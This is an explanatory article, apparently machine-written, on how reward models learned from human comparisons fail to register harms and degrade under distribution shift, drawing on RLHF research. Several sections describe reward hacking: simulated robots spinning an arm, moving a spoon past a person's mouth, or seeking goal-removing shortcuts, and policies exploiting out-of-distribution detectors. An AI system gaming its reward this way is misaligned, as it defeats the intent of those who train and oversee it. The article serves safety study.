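# Why learned reward functions miss harms, and how they behave outside their training data

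## How a reward function is learned from human judgments

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by trial and error. The system acts, a rule called the reward function gives a number to what it did, and training adjusts the system so that the number tends to go up. In a video game, that number can be the score. Nobody knows how to write down a rule for a tidy room, a helpful answer or a fair summary, so developers fit one to human judgments. They show people examples of behaviour, ask which they prefer, and train a second system, the reward model, to predict the choices. This technique, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), became widely known with the release of ChatGPT in 2022, and companies still use it to train language models.

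People can judge only a sample of behaviour, but the reward model scores whatever the trained system does, including behaviour unlike anything in the sample. If the judges never saw a particular harm, the score may stay the same or even rise when that harm occurs. The open question is how accurately a reward model that fits the sample scores behaviour outside it.

### States, actions and return

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that has to move a box from one side of a room to the other. The state of the room at each moment includes where the robot is, where the box is, and what lies in between. When the robot takes an action, such as a step forward, the state changes. The sequence of states and actions from start to finish is called a trajectory. Training changes the robot's policy, which is the rule that picks an action in each state.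 Today the policy is usually a neural network that assigns a probability to every available action.

Suppose the reward function gives 1 point at the step when the box arrives and 0 at every other step. The return is the sum of the rewards along a trajectory, and it usually includes a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ at 0.9, a delivery five steps from now is worth 0.59 and one ten steps from now is worth 0.35, so training favours the shorter route. If a vase of water blocks the shorter route, these values stay the same because the formula does not include the vase, so a well-trained robot will probably knock it over. A reward function misses a harm in this sense when its score does not change with the harm.

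Reward learning for language models uses a simpler version of the same scheme. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) treats the prompt as the state and the whole answer as one action, after which the episode ends. Rewards are normally not discounted, and the entire answer gets a single score. Conversations with several turns still involve longer trajectories.

### From comparisons to a reward model

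Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed that a reward function learned from human judgments could be used to train fairly complex behaviour. Contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second video clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game. They picked the better clip, called a tie, or passed if they could not compare the two. A typical judgment took three to five seconds. The researchers trained a reward model on these comparisons and used its scores to train the policy. Throughout training, contractors compared new clips of the policy's behaviour.

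With 700 human comparisons per task, the simulated robots did nearly as well as when trained on the true reward, the score that would reflect everything the people concerned care about. Researchers know the true reward only in artificial tasks like these, where somebody has defined it. Around 900 comparisons, less than an hour's work, were enough to teach a simulated robot to do backflips, a behaviour with no obvious reward formula. The method needs little human time because people gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment, and the reward model scored the rest.

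The language-model version took its standard form in InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT, which Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe. It ran roughly as follows:

1. A team of about 40 contractors wrote example answers, and OpenAI trained its GPT-3 model to imitate them, on a set of about 13,000 prompts.
2. For some 33,000 prompts, the contractors ranked between four and nine machine-written answers. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs.
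3. OpenAI fitted a reward model to those pairs.
4. The policy then answered prompts from a set of 31,000, with no human labels at all, and training pushed it towards answers that the reward model scored highly.

Two details of this process affected what the reward model could learn. Most of the ranked answers came from models that OpenAI had trained by imitation in the first step, and only some came from policies that had already been through the last step. When comparing answers for training, the contractors prioritized helpfulness to the user, but in the final evaluations OpenAI asked them to prioritize truthfulness and harmlessness, "since this is what we really care about".

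To turn choices into scores, both projects used the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It links the scores of two items, r(A) and r(B), to the chance that a person prefers the first:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

If one answer scores 2 and another scores 1, the formula gives the first a 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or 73%, chance of being preferred. Scores of 102 and 101 would give the same result, because only the difference matters. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings gives the odds of a win. For a video clip, r is the sum of the scores of its individual moments.

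The model is fitted by minimising a loss, which for each comparison is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's choice. If one answer scores 2 and the other scores 1, the loss is 0.31 when the person chose the first. When the person chose the second, the loss is 1.31, and the fitting procedure moves the two scores closer together or reverses them. Repeating this over tens of thousands of comparisons produces a network that gives a score to any text, including kinds of text that no labeler ever compared.

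### Held-out accuracy

Developers usually check a reward model by measuring its held-out accuracy. They set some comparisons aside, fit the model to the others, and count how often it gives the higher score to the item people preferred in the comparisons they set aside. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time, and even a good model is unlikely to reach 100% because people disagree with one another.

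Ouyang and colleagues split their labelers into five groups, trained a reward model on four groups and tested it on the fifth. The model correctly predicted 69.6% of the new labelers' choices, compared with 72.4% for labelers whose judgments were in the training data. Two training labelers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, so the model predicted a labeler's choices about as well as another labeler would have. This is good evidence that the model had not just memorised a few people's tastes.

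Accuracy on held-out comparisons is much weaker evidence about unfamiliar behaviour, because those comparisons come from the same sort of prompts and answers as the training data. The average can also hide a consistent error. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, asked labelers to make small edits that improved machine-written summaries. Their larger reward model preferred the improved version 82.8% of the time, and a separate group of people did so 84.1% of the time. But when the improvement made the summary shorter, the model preferred it only 62.6% of the time, against 76.4% for people, a bias toward longer summaries that was not visible in the overall figure. Doubling the number of training comparisons raised accuracy by only about 1.1 percentage points.

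Newer benchmarks are meant to be harder. *RewardBench 2* (2025) uses unseen prompts written by people and has the reward model pick the best of more than two answers. It also notes that benchmarks are difficult to compare by how well they predict the results of training, since the correlation depends on the tasks chosen. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models follow the preferences of individual users, compared how reward models ranked on benchmark accuracy with how they ranked in two uses. These were best-of-N, where a policy writes N answers and the reward model picks one, and full reinforcement learning. The Spearman correlation between the rankings, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation, was 0.26 for best-of-N and 0.37 for reinforcement learning. For two older datasets adapted for the same purpose, it was between 0.03 and 0.14.

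These numbers warrant some caution. They are all multiples of 1/35, which is what a ranking of just six models would produce, and a measure that gives more weight to the top of the ranking put the new benchmark above 0.9. Still, a developer who picks the reward model with the best held-out accuracy can't be sure it will train the best policy.

### The KL penalty

In the last step of the pipeline the policy produces answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers rarely let this run freely. They subtract a penalty for moving away from the model that the policy started as. In the version that Stiennon and colleagues used, the full reward for an answer y to a prompt x is:

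R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

Here r is the reward model's score, π(y|x) is the probability that the current policy gives to the answer, and π₀(y|x) is the probability under the starting model. If training has made an answer 100 times as likely as it was at the start, the logarithm of that ratio is 4.6, so with β at 0.1 the penalty lowers the answer's score by 0.46. The average of this logarithm over the policy's answers is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, which is why the term is called the KL penalty. A larger β keeps the policy closer to the starting model, which leaves it less room to increase reward.

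Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for including the KL penalty. It keeps the policy from collapsing into one type of answer, and it keeps the answers similar to those on which the reward model was trained. The second reason implies that the reward model's scores are reliable only for such answers. When the policy moves too far from them, the learned reward keeps rising after the true reward has begun to fall, which is called overoptimisation.

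The penalty measures only how far the policy has moved from the starting model. If the starting model was already fairly likely to give a harmful answer, the policy can keep giving that answer with little or no penalty.

### Rewards from other sources

Comparisons are one of several sources of rewards. The oldest source is a rule written by hand. Lambert's example is a thermostat that earns a point whenever the room is within two degrees of the target temperature. Anyone can read a rule like this and see what it leaves out, such as the heating bill.

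A reward function can also be learned from demonstrations. In inverse reinforcement learning, an algorithm uses a person's demonstrations of a task to infer what reward the person seems to be pursuing. The survey *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019) notes that preference learning tries to infer the same hidden reward function, but from comparisons rather than the person's own behaviour. Demonstrations are no use for tasks people cannot do, and Christiano and colleagues give the example of controlling a robot with many joints and a very non-human shape. The method in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) combines both kinds of data, starting from recorded human play and adding comparisons during training.

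The most recent addition is a reward that a program computes by checking the answer, as with a maths problem that has a known solution. Lambert dates the name, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, to his group's work on the Tülu 3 model in late 2024, and credits the DeepSeek R1 model with making it popular. This method doesn't need a model to extrapolate from human labels. But a program that compares the final number with an answer key gives full marks to a correct number whatever the text above it contains. Developers also still use reward models. The last stage of R1's training combines checked problems with reward models fitted to general preferences, and some developers also have a language model grade answers against written rubrics.

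### Where the concern comes from

Amodei and colleagues raised the worry about extrapolation in 2016, before any of these chatbots existed. They sorted possible accidents in machine learning by where the process goes wrong. The designer may choose the wrong objective, as when a robot rewarded only for moving a box knocks over a vase. The designer may be able to recognise good behaviour but find it impractical to check often, which leads to "bad extrapolations from limited samples". Or the training data may be inadequate for the situations the system will meet.

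"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" suggests training a model to predict the reward and using it to estimate the reward for episodes that no person has evaluated, which is close to what RLHF became. It also warns that a learned reward function with very many inputs could have pathologically high values in some direction, and that an agent might find them.

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues tested agents trained on human comparisons gathered only at the start of training, when the policy was still poor. In Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but did not try to score, so the same volley repeated endlessly. The reward model had captured part of the true reward, and the policy maximised that part. Collecting comparisons throughout training worked much better, but people must keep judging for as long as the policy keeps changing.

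Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, turned the method into a research programme at DeepMind. They separated learning what to achieve, which is the reward model's role, from learning how to achieve it, which is the policy's. If a reward model captured a user's intentions accurately enough, they reasoned, side effects and many related problems should disappear, because the model would score them badly. They assumed that such accuracy was possible, arguing that most humans learn to read other people's intentions and that machine learning handles fuzzy concepts well when it has enough labelled examples. They acknowledged poor performance outside the training data as a problem, but thought it compatible with this assumption.

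Leike and colleagues point out that with unlimited data from the right distribution, even a lookup table would work as a reward model. Real training data is limited, so the reward model has to be accurate in states the agent has never visited, in order to steer the policy towards good behaviour and away from bad behaviour that it has not yet tried. It therefore has to give a disaster a low score before any human judge has seen one. This is a problem of distribution shift, a difference between the inputs on which developers trained a model and those on which they use it. Leike and colleagues knew of no principled solution, but they suggested two fallbacks: handing unfamiliar inputs to a human operator, and widening the training data until it covers every relevant case.

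## What the training data leave undetermined

A reward model can match every comparison in its training data and still be wrong about a harm, because many different reward functions match the same comparisons. The error can take three forms. The first is silence, where the score does not change when the harm occurs. The second is a wrong weight, where the model gives points to something that merely accompanied good behaviour in the training data. The third is an arbitrary value, where the score for something absent from training, such as a new object, depends on how developers set up the network rather than on any human judgment.

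All three follow from the way comparisons enter the fitting, and a very small reward function is enough to show it.

### A reward with a few weights

Suppose a reward model for a cleaning robot describes each run by a list of numbers, called features and written φ. They might be the number of rooms cleaned, the litres of water used and the number of vases broken. The reward multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results:

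r = w·φ = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + w₃φ₃

With such a reward, the Bradley-Terry formula depends only on the differences between the features of the two runs:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−w·d)), where d = φ(A) − φ(B)

Fitting changes the weights in small steps. When the person chose run A, the step for weight j is proportional to (1 − P) × dⱼ, where P is the model's predicted probability of that choice and dⱼ is A's value for feature j minus B's. If the two runs in every pair broke the same number of vases, whether none or three each, the difference for vases is always zero and no comparison changes the weight on broken vases.

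The vase weight therefore keeps its initial value, unless the developers add the usual small penalty on large weights, which shrinks it to zero. At zero, breaking a vase doesn't change the reward, as with the box-moving robot. If there is no penalty and the weight started at a random number, the first broken vase raises or lowers the reward by an arbitrary amount. Likewise, when a robot trained on grass and dirt first encounters lava, its training data haven't determined the weight on lava.

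A wrong weight needs two features that move together. Say the robot always used exactly one litre of water per room. Write x for rooms and z for litres. The differences in x and z are then equal in every pair, so

w_x d_x + w_z d_z = (w_x + w_z) d_x

and the comparisons determine only the sum of the two weights. If people care about clean rooms and not at all about water, the true weights are 1 and 0. Weights of 0.5 and 0.5 predict every choice just as well. Fitting also tends to end there, because equal differences move both weights by equal amounts, and because an even split has the smallest sum of squares, which is what the usual penalty keeps down.

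Suppose one run cleans no rooms and pours out ten litres (x = 0, z = 10), while another, the run that people want, cleans one room with one litre. The true weights give these runs 0 and 1 points, but the learned reward gives them 5 and 1, so a policy that maximises the learned reward will flood the floor.

The comparisons also do not determine whether the water is harmless. If people dislike water damage so much that the true weights are 2 per room and −1 per litre, the sum is still 1. They therefore make the same choices on every training pair, and training produces the same reward model. Its held-out accuracy is also unchanged, because the held-out runs used one litre per room too.

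A neural network computes its own features from raw input, so nobody can read off its weights this way. But when two quantities vary together in its training data, the data still don't determine how much the reward should depend on each.

### What a complete set of comparisons would settle

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) formally derives how much each kind of data leaves undetermined, and shows that several reward functions can fit equally well even with unlimited data. When the data are comparisons, this ambiguity can be harmless. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) restates one of the earlier paper's results, which assumes that the person sees everything relevant, makes errors at the rate the Bradley-Terry formula predicts, and compares all possible trajectories. The choice probabilities then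 determine every trajectory's return up to a single shared constant, which is enough to determine the best policy.

The trouble in the cleaning example therefore comes from missing comparisons. If anyone had compared runs in which water and rooms varied independently, the fitting would have determined a separate weight for each.

*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) proves three exceptions for the standard formula, which adds up the rewards within each clip. The first concerns tasks that can end at different times. For example, a robot might lose 1 point per step until it reaches an exit. Adding 2 points to every step changes the totals of two equally long clips by the same amount, so people's choices between them fit both versions. But the robot hurries to the exit under the original reward and stays away from it under the altered one, which gives it 1 point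 per step.

The second exception is a clip of only one step, which carries no information about the discount factor, the weight given to later consequences. The third is a judge who makes no errors. In the Bradley-Terry model, only the error rate shows how far apart two scores are, so this judge reveals only the order of the outcomes. That order may not be enough to decide whether a safe, middling outcome is better than a gamble between a good and a bad one.

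### Starting values in language models

Developers usually build a reward model for text by fitting a language model already trained on a huge amount of text to the comparisons, rather than starting from random weights. Whatever the comparisons don't determine is then likely to carry over from the earlier model.

In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) followed up an odd result from their earlier work, in which reward models scored every item in their vocabulary as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" One developer had trained two of these models on the same preference data, starting one from Google's Gemma and the other from Meta's Llama. The Gemma-based model gave its top scores to variants of "Love", while the Llama-based model gave them to variants of "Freedom".

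The new study trained its own pairs of reward models, one from Gemma and one from Llama, with identical data and settings, and tracked how each ranked words about individual achievement and words about relationships. The gap between the two models' rankings was widest at the start, narrowed, and levelled off about a third of the way through training on some 77,000 comparisons. Mitigating the difference took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more. In an exploratory test with Alibaba's Qwen models, even 100,000 comparisons did not close the gap with either Gemma or Llama. The original language models' word probabilities already showed the same leanings before any preference training.

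Extra data narrowed the gap in one case, so the comparisons must contain some information about these values, though perhaps not much. One-word answers are also very different from typical chatbot use. Still, the experiment shows that two reward models trained on the same judgments can end up with different values.

The values a reward model inherits from the original language model may sometimes help. The language model was trained on plenty of text about floods and broken glass, so the reward model's starting score for a harm that no labeler compared is probably more sensible than a random number. But the preference data contain no human judgment to check that score against.

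### Accurate predictions and bad policies

In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) use the term "reward misidentification" for cases where a learned reward predicts held-out judgments well but yields bad behaviour when a policy optimises it. They measured how badly a policy can behave in such cases.

The experiments used three simulated robot tasks. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm has to move its tip to a target. In Feeding, a robot brings food on a spoon to a person's mouth, and in Itch Scratching it scratches a spot on a person's arm. Each task has a known true reward, so the researchers could generate preferences by computer and check the result exactly. They took a well-trained policy, replaced between 0% and 100% of its actions with random ones, and recorded 324 trajectories. Pairing each trajectory with every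 other gave 52,326 comparisons. The researchers fitted a reward model to these comparisons, then trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true reward.

| Task | Reward model's test accuracy | Success rate with learned reward | Success rate with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

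Reinforcement learning sometimes fails for reasons unrelated to the reward, so the two policies were also scored with the learned reward. In all three tasks, the worse policy got the higher score. In Feeding, the policy trained on the learned reward scored 277 under that reward and −27 under the true reward. The policy trained on the true reward scored 124 under the learned reward and 129 under the true one.

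The reward learned in Feeding failed because it depended on a signed difference in position between spoon and mouth, whereas the true reward falls as the distance between them grows. With the mouth at 0, a spoon 30 cm in front of it is at −30 and a spoon 20 cm behind it is at +20. Most training trajectories approached from the front, and between −30 and 0, a reward that rises with the signed number ranks positions in the same order as one that falls with distance. Beyond 0, the true reward falls but the learned reward keeps rising, so the robot learned to move the spoon towards the person's head and even behind it.

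In Reacher, the policy folded the arm up and spun it instead of reaching for the target. High joint speed was slightly correlated with high reward in the training data, so the reward model gave speed a small positive weight. The policy then spun the arm so much faster than in the training trajectories that, even with this small weight, speed earned more reward than reaching the target. The same reward model correctly gave a lower score to a trajectory in which the arm only folded up than to one in which it reached the target.

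Tien and colleagues then varied the set-up to see what made the problem better or worse:

- **Distractor features.** The true reward in Reacher depends only on the distance to the target and the effort of the movement. When the researchers removed irrelevant inputs such as joint angles and speeds, the policy improved drastically, and the more of them they left in, the worse it did. Removing irrelevant inputs didn't help in Feeding, because the misused input there was the spoon's position, which the true reward does depend on.
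- **Label noise.** They simulated judges who chose with some randomness, gave less weight to the early part of a clip, skipped pairs in which both clips were bad, or gave the wrong answer 10% of the time. Test accuracy stayed high while the policies got much worse. For two of the four kinds of judge, it was as high as with perfect labels or higher.
- **Hidden features.** In a version of Feeding where the learned reward otherwise worked well, with 97.3% success, they hid the information about the food from the reward model. Success fell to 4.0%. The robot still brought the spoon close to the mouth, but it spilled the food. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99.0% of the time without seeing the food, so the gap in the reward model did the damage.

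The learned reward failed on the Itch Scratching task even with clean labels, no distractors and every relevant input available. A proper scratch requires contact, movement away from the last point of contact, and limited force, all at once. Performance rose drastically when the researchers added a single input indicating whether a scratch had happened. The reward model had not learned to combine the original inputs to detect this itself.

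Using a larger network did not solve the problem either. The researchers compared learned and true rewards directly with EPIC, a measure of distance between reward functions. A larger reward model was closer to the true reward than a smaller one on states in the training data (0.210 against 0.233), but further away on states that policies reached during reinforcement learning (0.707 against 0.598). Held-out accuracy can reflect only the distance on the training data.

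Tien and colleagues also tried two remedies. One penalized the policy for visiting states that a second network estimated to be unlike the reward model's training data. The policy learned to exploit that network as well and did even worse. For the other, they collected new comparisons from the current policy over 50 rounds and added them to the old ones. The reward model still predicted preferences accurately, and the policy still performed poorly. This result seems at odds with that of Christiano and colleagues, who found that comparisons gathered throughout training worked much better than early ones alone. Tien and colleagues describe their test as preliminary, so it suggests only that fresh comparisons do not always fix the problem.

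The failure did not appear in HalfCheetah, a task with a simulated running robot, where the learned reward roughly agreed with the true one once it had been trained on 7,140 comparisons. The true reward in this task depends almost entirely on forward speed, which the reward model received directly as an input.

The experiments used small networks in simulation and averaged results over three training runs. The main experiments also had no equivalent of the KL penalty, which keeps a language model's policy near the training data. The success rates should therefore not be assumed to hold for chatbots. But the experiments do show that a policy can still fail almost completely when the learned reward function's test accuracy is well above 90% and the labels are perfect.

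### Rewards learned from images

In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) trained reward models on the exact true reward for each step of an expert policy's behaviour, which is even better data than perfect comparisons. They then looked inside the networks to see what the models had learned.

Their first environment was a small grid, shown as an 11-by-11-pixel greyscale image. An agent earned 1 point when it moved onto a goal square, and 0 otherwise. The reward model received the images from before and after each move. To apply the true rule, the model has to find the goal in the first image and check whether the agent covers it in the second. But when the researchers measured how strongly each pixel affected the output, nearly all the influence came from the second image.

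They guessed that the network had learned a shortcut. An agent that reaches the goal hides it from view, so a reward model can score these images correctly by giving 1 point whenever no goal is visible. They tested this with handmade images. When they deleted the goal, the model gave about 1 point, although the agent had not reached a goal. When the grid had two goals and the agent was on one of them, the model gave about 0. When there were many goals, it gave a large negative number.

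Michaud and colleagues imagine an object that removes every goal from the grid when the agent touches it. An agent following the learned reward would go straight to that object and earn zero true reward. No such object existed in training, so the training data could not distinguish reaching a goal from removing it.

The second set of experiments used Atari games. In Seaquest, the reward model relied mostly on the score display, because a change in those pixels was enough to predict a point. In Breakout, it relied on the ball. The score display couldn't be used the same way in Breakout because it updates one step after the reward arrives.

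A wrong reward does not always lead to a bad policy. In a grid with two goals, the first reward model's output was quite different from the true reward, yet a policy trained on it did almost as well as one trained on the true reward. The output was about 0 on a goal and slightly negative elsewhere, so reaching a goal was still the best option. When the researchers removed the score display from Seaquest, the reward model's output became much noisier, but a policy trained on it still scored 540 points, compared with 712 with the display in place. Policies trained on the true reward scored 934 without the display and 1,746 with it.

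An audit of which inputs affect the score will therefore flag many harmless errors along with the dangerous ones. It also works only if someone thinks of the right test image.

### Comparisons that separate features

More data of the same kind helps little. For the cleaning robot, another 100,000 comparisons between runs that use one litre per room would determine the sum of the two weights more precisely, but would not help determine how that sum is divided between them.

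Real correlations are rarely perfect, so a larger dataset contains a few more informative pairs. If one pair in a thousand separates water from rooms, 50,000 pairs contain about 50 that help. This may be why the success rate on Feeding rose from 5.7% to 43.7% and then 60.3% as Tien and colleagues raised the number of comparisons from 780 to 7,140 and then 52,326. Over the same range, Reacher rose only from 4.0% to 10.0%, and Itch Scratching from 0% to 1.3%.

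One well-chosen pair can narrow down the weights more than thousands of ordinary ones. If people compare a room cleaned with one litre of water to the same room cleaned with five, the number of rooms cancels out and the choice depends only on the weight for water. If they pick each about equally often, that weight should be near zero, and if they regularly pick the one-litre room, it should be negative. A preference for the wanted run over the ten-litre flood would also rule out equal positive weights, because it implies w_x + w_z > 10w_z.

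Pairs like these resemble a controlled experiment, in which everything stays fixed except the factor being tested. Identifying that factor is the hard part, because either a person has to think of water or an algorithm has to pick out runs in which the water varies.

Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, tried to automate the choice. In several of their test tasks, an agent carries a glass of water across a grid to a goal. The water ripples while the agent moves and settles when it stops. In runs that go straight to the goal, still water predicts success, so a reward model may learn to reward standing still anywhere.

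The IMPEC method keeps a range of plausible network weights instead of a single set. It selects the run whose place in a ranking, once known, would most reduce uncertainty about those weights. A person compares this run with others until its position is clear, and the algorithm then infers how it compares with the rest of the ranking. For example, if run A beats B and B beats C, the algorithm infers that A beats C, so the person doesn't need to compare them.

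With the same number of human judgments, IMPEC had a higher average score than standard training on all six tasks, although the margin was tiny on two. In a task where the agent had to cross a row of lava squares, IMPEC averaged 17.65 and standard training 8.70, mostly because fewer IMPEC runs settled on the wrong goal. Each task had only five runs, and the researchers call the statistical evidence "not particularly strong". Two older methods for selecting informative comparisons were often no better than standard training.

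IMPEC also selects only from existing runs. If every recorded run uses one litre per room, no pair of runs can separate the weights, whatever the selection rule.

### Reasons and inferred intent

Another option is to ask people why they made a choice. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, built simulated tasks in which a robot arm must handle the larger of two cubes. In the picking task, the larger cube was always red during training. A standard reward model predicted 98.0% of held-out preferences correctly, but when the researchers swapped the colours, its accuracy fell to 54.0%, close to chance. In a version that used camera images, accuracy after the swap was 16.7%, so the model usually favoured the wrong cube.

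In a pushing task with the same kind of confusion and no camera images, however, accuracy stayed at 98.7%. The training data allowed both interpretations, and the network learned different ones in different tasks.

One method adds a short reason, such as "the cube is larger", to a person's choice between two trajectories. A language model converts the reason into a direction in the space where the reward model represents trajectories. The method splits each trajectory's representation into a part along that direction and a part at right angles to it. Training makes the first part account for the person's choice and, in the stricter version, pushes the second part to give both trajectories equal reward. Colour can then no longer explain the preference, as long as it falls in the second part.

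After training on two tasks with opposite colour patterns, Hwang and colleagues' reward model, which learns from reasons as well as comparisons, reached 82.0% accuracy on the picking task with swapped colours. A standard model trained on the same two tasks reached 60.0%. With reasons for only a quarter of the comparisons, their model still reached 78.3%. When they varied the number of comparisons per task from 200 to 2,000, the other methods they tested improved only marginally before levelling off, while theirs reached 91.3%. The extra comparisons became useful when reasons indicated which feature they were about.

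A computer generated both the preferences and the reasons in these experiments. People's reasons may be vague, incomplete or wrong, and they will omit any harm that nobody noticed in the clips.

Reasons mainly address wrong weights, but *GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026) also addresses arbitrary values. In its example, a person shows a robot how to pack a paintbrush for an art class. The resulting reward function may give an arbitrary score to modelling clay, which was not in its training data, although the person would want the clay packed too.

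GIFT leaves the learned reward unchanged and translates new situations into familiar ones. It works in three steps:

1. A language model compares the person's demonstrations with ordinary robot movements in the same scenes and writes down the likely intent, for example "pack art supplies".
2. When new objects appear, the language model decides which of them matter for that intent. It matches each relevant object to one from training, so that clay counts as a paintbrush, and labels the rest as distractors.
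3. The original reward function scores the translated scene.

The person never states their intent, so the language model infers it. In another example, somebody keeps a coffee cup away from a laptop. A reward function fitted to those movements might encode "avoid laptops", when the person wanted to keep liquids away from anything water could damage.

Amin and colleagues tested GIFT on four simulated tabletop tasks using more than 50 unseen objects, and measured how often it picked the trajectory the person would prefer. It beat the next best method by 7% on the two simpler tasks and 20% on the two harder ones. The other methods matched objects by appearance, by the similarity of their descriptions, or with a language model that wasn't given the person's inferred intent. Matching by description tends to pair a paintbrush with a toothbrush. GIFT also worked on a physical robot arm in two of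 the tasks.

The result now depends on the inferred intent, and GIFT does not abstain or ask the user when the language model's inference is uncertain. An open pot of paint is an art supply, so under the intent "pack art supplies" it would presumably get the same score as a paintbrush, even if it ruined the bag. GIFT treats any object that the language model labels irrelevant as a distractor, whatever damage the object could do.

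## How accuracy falls when prompts, answers or surroundings change

Hwang and colleagues swapped the colours of their cubes to test whether the reward model would still work. In ordinary use, changes happen without anyone planning them: users ask about new subjects, developers replace the model that writes the answers, a robot moves to another building, or people change their minds about what is acceptable. Held-out comparisons can't show how much such a change reduces accuracy, so researchers have to build separate tests.

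### What can change

For language models, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, distinguish two shifts. In a prompt shift, the prompts come from somewhere new. A reward model fitted to summaries of Reddit posts might have to score summaries of news articles. In a response shift, the prompts stay the same but a different writer answers them, for example because the developer has moved to a newer language model. (Reinforcement learning also produces a response shift by itself, since the policy's answers change as it learns.)

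For robots and other agents, the environment can change too. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, divide each step of an agent's interaction with its environment into five parts that can change separately. A cleaning robot might start in a different room, see through a fogged camera, move on a worn wheel, slip on a wet floor, or be given a new rule about which rooms matter. In their grid-world experiments, the ranking of learning algorithms depended on which part they changed. They conclude that good performance under one shift does not establish robustness to another. None of the earlier studies they selected had tested a change in what the agent observes or in how its body carries out its actions. They study agents rather than learned rewards, but a reward model that scores camera images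 would also have to handle fogged ones.

Human preferences may also drift over time, as *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović, 2025) mentions. Suppose a company tightens its rules on diet advice. The prompts and answers look the same, but some answers that used to win comparisons should now lose them. A reward model fitted to the old labels will get these wrong, and checks for unfamiliar inputs won't detect the errors because the inputs are familiar. A benchmark with a fixed answer key can't measure these errors either until somebody relabels it.

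### Translated prompts and answers

LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023), in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, made an early attempt to measure prompt and response shift separately. They first tested an open-source reward model on summary comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues had collected, which resembled its training data. Then they used software to translate the prompts, the answers or both into French, Spanish and German, and averaged the results.

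| Prompts | Answers | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% |

Guessing would get 50%, so the model lost more than a third of its advantage over guessing when both prompts and answers were translated. Translating the answers caused most of the drop. In a second experiment, the researchers inserted, deleted or replaced words at random, and even completely random prompts lowered accuracy less than they expected. The model seems to have judged the answers partly without regard to the prompts, so it could miss harms that depend on the question. For example, "take two tablets" can be good advice for one patient and dangerous for another.

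Translation software makes mistakes, and some may have changed which summary was better, so part of the fall in accuracy may not be due to the reward model. The study also covers only one reward model and one task.

The last column of the table concerns calibration, which is the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. Here confidence means the Bradley-Terry probability of the answer that the reward model scores higher. If the model is 80% confident on each of 100 pairs, it should be right on about 80 of them. To measure this, LeVine and colleagues sorted the pairs into ten bins by confidence and averaged the gaps, giving each bin a weight equal to its share of the pairs:

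calibration error = Σ (share of pairs in the bin) × |average confidence − accuracy|

Calibration matters for training because the gap between two answers' scores determines the reward model's confidence that one is better. A gap of 2.2 points corresponds to 90% confidence, and a gap of 0.4 to 60%. When an overconfident model gets a pair wrong, it scores the worse answer well above the better one, and training pushes the policy strongly toward the worse answer.

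By changing words at random, LeVine and colleagues could increase the shift gradually. When they altered a few words in the answers, accuracy fell faster than confidence, so the model became overconfident. When they altered many, confidence dropped sharply and caught up with the fall in accuracy. The model was better calibrated on near-gibberish than on ordinary answers. The translated answers behaved like text with about 15% of its words altered, which is in the overconfident range. LeVine and colleagues do not claim that scrambled words represent any real shift, and they doubt that the original preference labels still apply to heavily scrambled text. But if the pattern holds more widely, low confidence is useful for detecting nonsense but unreliable for detecting fluent answers that are only slightly unfamiliar.

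They also tested an alarm based on the level of the scores. For a pair of answers with scores r₁ and r₂, the energy score is

energy = −log(exp(r₁) + exp(r₂))

Scores of 2 and 1 give an energy of −2.31, while scores of 0.5 and −0.5 give −0.81. The model's confidence is 73% in both cases, but the second pair has higher energy, so it counts as less familiar.

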